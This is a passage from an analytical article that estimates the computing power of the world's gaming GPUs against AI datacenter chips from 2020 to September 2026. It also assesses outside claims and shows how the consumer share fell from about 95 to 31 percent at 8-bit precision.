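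AI Impacts also compared its total with the computing power used to train PaLM, a Google language model. The training took about 0.01 percent of the estimated capacity for 64 days. AI Impacts found that share plausible, but the check is weak, since 0.1 or 0.001 percent would have seemed plausible too.

Even so, the total based on money and the total based on units are close. The 2023 figure includes datacenter GPUs, while the 2026 figure covers three and a half more years of faster gaming cards. Neither difference is large enough to suggest that either method is badly wrong.

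Newer totals cover AI computing. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's flagship AI chips from 2022 onward and leaves out gaming GPUs. AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) puts global AI computing capacity at nearly 100 zettaflops (10²³ FLOP/s), up from about one zettaflop in 2022, but doesn't specify the number format. The computing power estimated above for gaming GPUs would equal 5 percent of that total at 32 bits and 38 percent at 8 bits.

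DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, guesses that the world's total computing power is 10²² operations per second. At 8 bits, gaming GPUs alone would have almost four times that. DeLong also attributes a 2006 total of 10¹⁷ to Hilbert and López, which is about 1/2,000 of their figure for 2007, so a unit error seems likely.

Jon Peddie Research's forecasts of the installed base are the closest thing to a current published count of desktop cards. The firm forecasts 193 million boards for 2030, well below the 240 million calculated here for 2026. If cards last five years on average, which is within the range the firm's forecasts imply, the calculation here would give 202 million from the same shipments.

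This check would be stronger if the firm's related forecasts were steadier. In late 2024 it expected 83 percent of desktop PCs to have a card within five years, according to a release reproduced in GFreeman's *Q3'24 PC Graphics AiB Shipments Decreased 14.5% Compared to the Last Quarter* (2024). The forecast was 87 percent in Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) and 103 percent in GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*. By the second quarter of 2026, Peddie had raised it to 130 percent, which would mean more cards than desktop PCs.

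### Thirty gigawatts of *Fortnite* players

Tim Sweeney claims that *Fortnite* players have up to 30 gigawatts of computing power. Wccftech reports that the game has 650 million registered accounts and 110 to 120 million monthly players. Thirty gigawatts is about 260 watts for each of 115 million monthly players, which is believable for a gaming PC under heavy load. It would be only 46 watts per registered account, so the claim must refer to monthly players.

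Data on graphics cards support the wattage for a whole PC. Abraham (2026), in *Did PC gaming emissions grow in 2025*, weighted the rated power of the most common GPUs on Steam by their shares and found an average of 164 watts in December 2025. Abraham lists the RTX 5070 at 300 watts and the RTX 5060 at 250, but Nvidia rates them at 250 and 145. Correcting both lowers the average to about 159 watts, which leaves 100 watts for the rest of the PC.

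As Wccftech points out, the claim adds up the machines of everyone who plays in a month rather than those running at one time. If every player used the full 260 watts for an hour a day, the average over 24 hours would be 1.25 gigawatts. On Steam, the record number of people logged in at once is about a fifth of the monthly users. The same fraction of *Fortnite*'s players would draw around 6 gigawatts at 260 watts each.

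The second missing step is converting electrical power to computing power. Even if all 115 million players had the average Steam gaming GPU, at 0.070 H100e, their machines would together equal only about 8 million H100s. At 700 watts each, those chips would need 5.6 gigawatts, not counting the servers and cooling around them. Thirty gigawatts of gaming machines therefore provides far less computing power than 30 gigawatts of AI datacenters. The players' actual total is lower still, because many people play *Fortnite* on consoles or cheap PCs.

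### 1.6 billion gamers with powerful GPUs

GAIMIN's *The Global Gaming Community's Untapped Supply Of Computing Power* states that 1.6 billion PC gamers have high-powered GPUs. GAIMIN wants to build a network that uses gamers' PCs for data processing, so a large number helps its case.

Makers have shipped only about 800 million discrete GPUs since the start of 2016, including those that no longer work. For 1.6 billion gamers to have a working one each, makers would have had to ship at least twice as many. The figure of 1.6 billion is also doubtful, since VoxBooster's *PC gaming hardware statistics 2026* (2026) cites the market researcher Newzoo's figure of 936 million PC players.

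The claim omits the step from players to graphics cards. Many people play on integrated graphics, and some share a computer. If each of the 350 million GPUs estimated above belonged to a different PC player, 37 percent of the players in Newzoo's total would have one.

Further down the same page, GAIMIN reduces the number to 500 million gamers with an "advanced" GPU that typically costs $1,000, for a total of $500 billion. Even 500 million is above the sampled range for gaming GPUs of every kind, and a typical price of $1,000 makes that number much less likely. Sales of desktop cards were running at about $35 billion a year in late 2025, so $500 billion would be more than 14 years of sales.

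Fast cards make up a small share of the gaming GPUs in use. In TweakTown's July list, the RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti, RTX 4070 Ti and RX 9070 XT accounted for 5.7 percent of the surveyed computers, which scales up to about 11 million PCs. Rarer models such as the RTX 4090 would add millions more. In 2018, Jon Peddie Research estimated that there were 20.7 million high-end PC gamers, 77 million mid-range ones and 470 million entry-level ones.

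### Judging someone else's estimate

1. Find out what one unit is. It could be a player, an account, a PC or a GPU, and a GPU count may or may not include integrated chips, consoles and datacenter hardware.
2. Look for the retirements. If the total rises each year by exactly that year's sales, the estimate has none.
3. Check the date of every input, especially the number of Steam users.
4. Make sure that both sides of a comparison use the same number format, and that neither uses sparse ratings.
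5. Ask whether the total describes machines that exist or machines running at the same time.
6. Multiply the number of units by a typical price and compare the result with yearly sales.
7. See whether the estimate has a range, and which input is responsible for most of it.

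## How the consumer share has fallen since 2020

By September 2026 the world's gaming GPUs had the capacity of about 19 million H100s, and AI datacenters had more than twice as much. At the end of 2020, gaming GPUs had about 20 times the capacity of the datacenter chips that analysts have managed to count. The consumer share is a simple fraction:

consumer share = consumer capacity ÷ (consumer capacity + datacenter capacity)

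Consumer capacity covers the gaming GPUs counted so far, and datacenter capacity covers accelerators sold for AI work, such as H100s and TPUs. The formula leaves out phones, consoles and all other hardware, so the result is not a share of the world's total computing power.

The consumer share has to be calculated with the same number format for gaming GPUs and datacenter chips. In September 2026, gaming GPUs had about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 32 bits, and datacenter chips had about 8.3 × 10²² operations per second at 8 bits. Combining those two figures gives a consumer share of 6 percent, while using 8-bit figures for both gives 31 percent.

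Retirements also need to be counted the same way in the gaming and datacenter totals. Gaming hardware is older on average, so ignoring retirements would raise its total from 19 million to 24 million H100e, but the datacenter total only from 42 million to 44 million. The consumer share would then be about 35 percent.

### How Epoch AI counts datacenter chips

The best public data on datacenter chips come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales of flagship AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. The estimates leave out Nvidia's gaming GPUs and its chips for self-driving cars, and count the L40, a lower-grade datacenter card, as zero. They start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for most of the others.

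The estimate for Nvidia starts with the company's quarterly revenue from "Compute," the part of its datacenter business that sells chips and servers rather than networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that hardware brings in 95 to 99 percent of that revenue. It then splits the revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

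For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100, in their first large quarter of sales, which ended in January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of the main model, the B200, at $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion would buy about 297,000 chips. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 198,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's figure for that quarter is 201,198. Each B200 has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so 201,198 of them add about 508,000 H100e.

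Prices are the hardest input to estimate. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip, and large customers get unpublished discounts. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000.

Nvidia has published one set of shipment figures that can be used to check the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so his 6 million equals 3 million chips as counted here. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Using 4 million and 3 million instead would add about 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 5 percent of the world total at the time. This check covers only Nvidia, but Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent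 of the capacity.

The evidence for the other companies is weaker. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom, which handles their production, by a price based on the cost of parts. The Huawei figures combine outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon figures. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for individual chips and quarters extend by about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The total should be more accurate, unless the errors all run in the same direction.

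### The datacenter total in late 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, based on data that ended partway through the last quarter of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a total of about 20 million for the end of 2025, roughly three times the figure a year earlier.

A figure for September 2026 has to be projected from a growth rate. Epoch AI says total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted that trend to the capacity sold each quarter. Those quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that they have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is the better guide to 2026.

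Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 9.7 million H100e for the first three quarters of 2025. At 2.5 times that amount, the same quarters of 2026 would add 24 million. Adding the 20 million from the end of 2025 gives 44 million.

Two other figures support this projection. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. If that refers to the total stock, the 16.5 million H100e sold by September 2025 would have reached 43 million a year later. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's TPU shipments were 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the 0.8 million shipped a year earlier. The older growth rate of 3.3 times a year would give a total stock of 49 million.

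Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips, because the stock grows so fast that old chips add little to the total. The total falls from 44 million to 42 million H100e if we apply the same kind of survival curve as for consumer GPUs, with the five-year mean lifetime that Epoch AI has used for datacenter GPUs.

### Filling in 2020 and 2021

The sales data don't cover the years before 2022, but Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs for those years in an older series, based on a list of known AI clusters. The list covers only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, so Epoch AI scaled it up to match the company's revenue. The series counts dense 16-bit operations and excludes retired GPUs. It gives 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2020 and 3.3 × 10²⁰ a year later. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives 0.14 million and 0.33 million H100e.

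Nvidia's revenue offers a check on these totals. The datacenter figures from fiscal 2023 onward come from Epoch AI's data, and the rest come from Nvidia's accounts.

| Nvidia's fiscal period | Gaming revenue ($ billion) | Datacenter revenue ($ billion) | Gaming as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 54% |
| Year to January 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 54% |
| Year to January 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 38% |
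| Year to January 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 18% |
| Year to January 2025 | 11.4 | 115.3 | 9% |
| February to October 2025 | 12.3 | 131.4 | 9% |

In the first two years, Nvidia's datacenter revenue was $17.3 billion, and Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of it came from chips. The A100, the leading datacenter chip of the time, cost about $12,000 and equals 0.315 H100e, which works out to about $38,000 per H100e. At that price, Nvidia would have sold 0.36 million H100e. In the older series, the stock of Nvidia computing power grew by 0.28 million H100e. The estimate from revenue should be higher, since many of the chips sold in 2020 were from the previous generation and offered less performance per dollar.

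For 2022, the older series implies that Nvidia added 0.53 million H100e of A100-generation chips, more than twice the 0.23 million in the sales data. This is probably because the older method assumes that a chip's price falls by 30 percent a year, which would have halved the A100's price by 2022 and doubled the number of chips estimated from Nvidia's revenue. The newer method uses reported prices, which had fallen much less. By the end of 2024 the two series nearly agree, at 3.9 million and 4.2 million H100e for Nvidia's chips before Blackwell. The table below uses the older series up to the end of 2021 and the sales data after that.

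A bigger gap in the early years is that the datacenter figure leaves out chips from makers other than Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that TPUs may have had as much total capacity as Nvidia's chips. If so, the datacenter figure for 2020 should be twice as high.

### The share from 2020 to 2026

The consumer column extends the September 2026 estimate to earlier years, using the same shipments, lifetimes and deduction for workstations, mining farms and servers. Card sales in each year before 2016 are assumed to equal 2016 sales, and each year's GPUs are assumed to be 25 percent faster than the previous year's.

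Estimating the 8-bit capacity of old cards requires another assumption, because gaming cards had no tensor cores before late 2018. The calculation counts no 8-bit capacity for cards sold before 2019 and applies the same ratio of 8-bit to 32-bit speed to all later ones. This is crude for 2019 and 2020, when Nvidia was selling some cards with twice the ratio of later cards and others with no tensor cores.

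| Date | Consumer GPUs in use (millions) | Consumer capacity (million H100e) | Datacenter capacity (million H100e) | Consumer share at 8 bits | Consumer share at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 400 | 2.8 | 0.14 | 95% | 99% |
| End of 2022 | 390 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 92% | 98% |
| End of 2024 | 345 | 11 | 6.9 | 61% | 87% |
| End of 2025 | 350 | 15 | 19 | 44% | 76% |
| September 2026 | 350 | 19 | 42 | 31% | 65% |

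The 2020 row is the least certain, but if the consumer figure were half as large and the datacenter figure twice as large, the consumer share would still be 83 percent. The 2022 row describes the end of the year, after Ethereum mining had stopped, so it doesn't depend on how one counts the millions of gaming cards that were in mining machines that spring.

The consumer share hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, even though datacenter capacity grew about fourfold, because the datacenter total was still small. It then fell 31 percentage points in two years and another 30 in less than two years after that.

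For September 2026, the low and high estimates of consumer capacity (14 million and 26 million H100e) give shares of 25 and 38 percent. The datacenter figure could also be wrong, but gaming GPUs would return to about half of the total only if both figures had large errors that understated their share. For example, the share would be 48 percent if the high consumer estimate were correct and the datacenter figure were too high by a factor of 1.5.

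The 32-bit column counts every H100e as 67 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's 32-bit speed. This overstates the 32-bit speed of newer datacenter chips, which is lower relative to their 8-bit speed. Nvidia rates a Blackwell chip at about 80 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, only a fifth more than the H100, while its 8-bit speed is two and a half times as high. The true consumer share at 32 bits is therefore probably above 65 percent.

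### When datacenters overtook gaming PCs

On the central estimate, datacenter capacity passed consumer capacity in the third quarter of 2025. Between the end of June and the end of September, the computing power of gaming GPUs rose from about 13.1 million to 14.1 million H100e, while datacenter capacity rose from about 12.4 million to 16.2 million.

The date depends on how many gaming cards there are and on which kind of arithmetic is counted. The next table scales the whole consumer series up or down to match each estimate for September 2026.

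| Measure | Consumer capacity, September 2026 | Datacenters overtook |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, count based on Steam | 12 million H100e | Around the end of 2024 |
| 8-bit, low estimate | 14 million H100e | First quarter of 2025 |
| 8-bit, central estimate | 19 million H100e | Third quarter of 2025 |
| 8-bit, high estimate | 26 million H100e | Around the start of 2026 |
| 16-bit with 32-bit totals, central estimate | 10 million H100e | Last quarter of 2024 |
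| 32-bit, central estimate | 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | Not yet |

The estimated date when datacenter capacity overtook consumer capacity at 8-bit precision varies by only about a year across all the plausible card counts. Datacenter capacity was tripling annually, so even doubling the consumer estimate delays that date by only about a year.

The number format matters more. The 16-bit row, which is the better guide for AI training, moves the crossover back to 2024. At 32 bits, gaming GPUs are still ahead in late 2026, and they will stay ahead until at least the summer of 2027 if datacenter additions keep growing 2.5 times a year.

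A delay between sale and use would also move these dates. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two quarters. With a one-quarter delay, the 8-bit crossover moves to the last quarter of 2025, and the consumer share in September 2026 rises from 31 to about 37 percent. Some of the gaming cards in the count are also still in warehouses, but they are a much smaller part of the total.

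Nvidia's data-center revenue passed its gaming revenue earlier, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. One reason for the gap is that GPUs sold in earlier years still count toward the stock. Another is that gaming GPUs provide computing power at a lower price. Nvidia earned roughly $220 for each gaming GPU it sold in late 2025, and an average new one has a capacity of about 0.08 H100e, so it earned about $2,800 per H100e. A B200 at $37,000 costs about $14,600 per H100e, five times as much. At those prices, a gaming business that brings in 9 percent of the revenue supplies about a third of the new capacity. Estimating computing power from revenue would therefore greatly understate the consumer share.

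### Why the share fell

The consumer share fell because datacenter chip sales grew, each datacenter chip became more powerful, and gaming shipments barely grew. The table separates these effects by comparing the same quarter in 2022 and 2025. The datacenter column covers only Nvidia, for which Epoch AI has data in both years, and the gaming column covers all discrete PC GPUs.

| | Nvidia datacenter GPUs | Discrete PC GPUs |
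|---|---|---|
| Units shipped, third quarter of 2022 | 0.22 million | about 14 million |
| Units shipped, third quarter of 2025 | 1.03 million | about 20 million |
| Growth in units | 4.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Growth in 8-bit capacity per unit | 6.9 times | about 2 times |
| Growth in new capacity per quarter | 32 times | about 2.8 times |

More powerful chips contributed more to the growth in datacenter computing capacity than higher unit sales did. The average datacenter GPU Nvidia shipped in the 2022 quarter had a third of the capacity of an H100, and the average one shipped three years later had the capacity of 2.3 H100s.

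Better technology accounts for only part of that improvement. Epoch AI lists the A100 at 400 watts and $12,000 and the B300, Nvidia's leading chip in late 2025, at 1,400 watts and $43,000. The B300 has eight times the A100's 8-bit capacity, but only about 2.3 times as much per watt and 2.2 times as much per dollar. The rest comes from making the product bigger, hotter and more expensive. Datacenter customers accept that because they can redesign their buildings around the chips. A gaming card has to fit in an ordinary PC, run from a wall socket and sell at a price households will pay.

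The gaming column makes consumer growth look stronger than it was, because the third quarter of 2022 fell in the slump at the end of the mining boom. Yearly shipments of desktop cards have shown no upward trend since 2016. The doubling in capacity per unit is an assumption based on the 25 percent yearly improvement used throughout the estimate. The real figure is unlikely to be very different, since the RTX 5090's dense 8-bit speed is 2.9 times that of the RTX 3090, which was released a little over four years earlier.

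Datacenter shipments have kept rising since then. Jon Peddie Research, which may define datacenter GPUs differently from Epoch AI, counted 3.75 million shipped in the third quarter of 2026. This growth has also begun to limit the supply of gaming cards through the memory shortage.

The memory shortage explains little of the fall so far. A new desktop card in 2026 averages about 0.12 H100e. If makers had shipped 10 million more of them by September, increasing shipments by more than a quarter, consumer capacity would have been about 1.2 million H100e higher and the consumer share would have been 32 or 33 percent instead of 31. The shortage would matter more if it lasted for years, because new cards are needed to replace old ones in the consumer stock.

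### Shares by units and by capacity

Gaming GPUs still far outnumber datacenter chips. Consumers have about 350 million discrete GPUs in use, compared with the 20.2 million AI chips in the Epoch AI data cited at the start. By that count, gaming PCs and laptops contain about 95 percent of the combined total.

The contrast is just as strong among new chips. In the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped about 17.9 million discrete PC GPUs, 83 percent of the total when Jon Peddie Research's 3.75 million datacenter GPUs are included. The PC GPUs averaged about 0.10 H100e each and added 1.8 million H100e in all. It takes 25 of them to match the 8-bit operations per second of one current Nvidia datacenter GPU. If the projection above is right, datacenter chips of all kinds added roughly 9.7 million H100e, so the PC GPUs supplied about 16 percent of the quarter's new capacity.

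Datacenter AI chips make up an even smaller share of all advanced chips, at less than 1 percent of those produced in 2022. Epoch AI's data for that year show about 870,000 units, although they cover only Nvidia and part of Google. In the same year, makers shipped about 66 million discrete PC GPUs, and Apple alone sold more than 200 million phones, most of them with processors made on advanced production lines. This share is useful for estimating how many products a rule on AI chips would affect, but it is a poor guide to where computing power is, since a phone processor and an A100 each count as one chip.

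The consumer share can also be measured by electrical power. In January 2026 the AI chips in Epoch AI's data would have drawn a little over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. If the average consumer GPU draws 100 watts under load, 350 million of them would draw 35 gigawatts. Gaming GPUs would then have had about three-quarters of the combined power rating, even though they had less than half of the 8-bit capacity. Their share of actual electricity use would be lower, because gaming PCs are off or idle most of the day and datacenter chips usually are not.

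### A growing total with a shrinking share

Consumer capacity has risen in every period in the table. At 8 bits, it grew from 2.8 million to 19 million H100e between the end of 2020 and September 2026, or about 40 percent a year. Some of that growth came from cards with tensor cores replacing cards without them. At 32 bits, which excludes the effect of that switch, capacity still more than tripled, from 1.6 × 10²¹ to 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

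All the growth in capacity came from newer cards being faster. The number of cards probably fell, from around 400 million in 2020 to around 350 million, because sales from 2022 to 2024 were too weak to replace all the cards that owners retired. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 2020 count relies partly on assumed sales before 2016.

The share fell because datacenter capacity grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year over the same period. In the first nine months of 2026, consumers gained about 4 million H100e and datacenters gained about 23 million. To keep the 44 percent share they had at the end of 2025, consumers would have needed 33 million H100e by September, more than double what they had at the start of the year.
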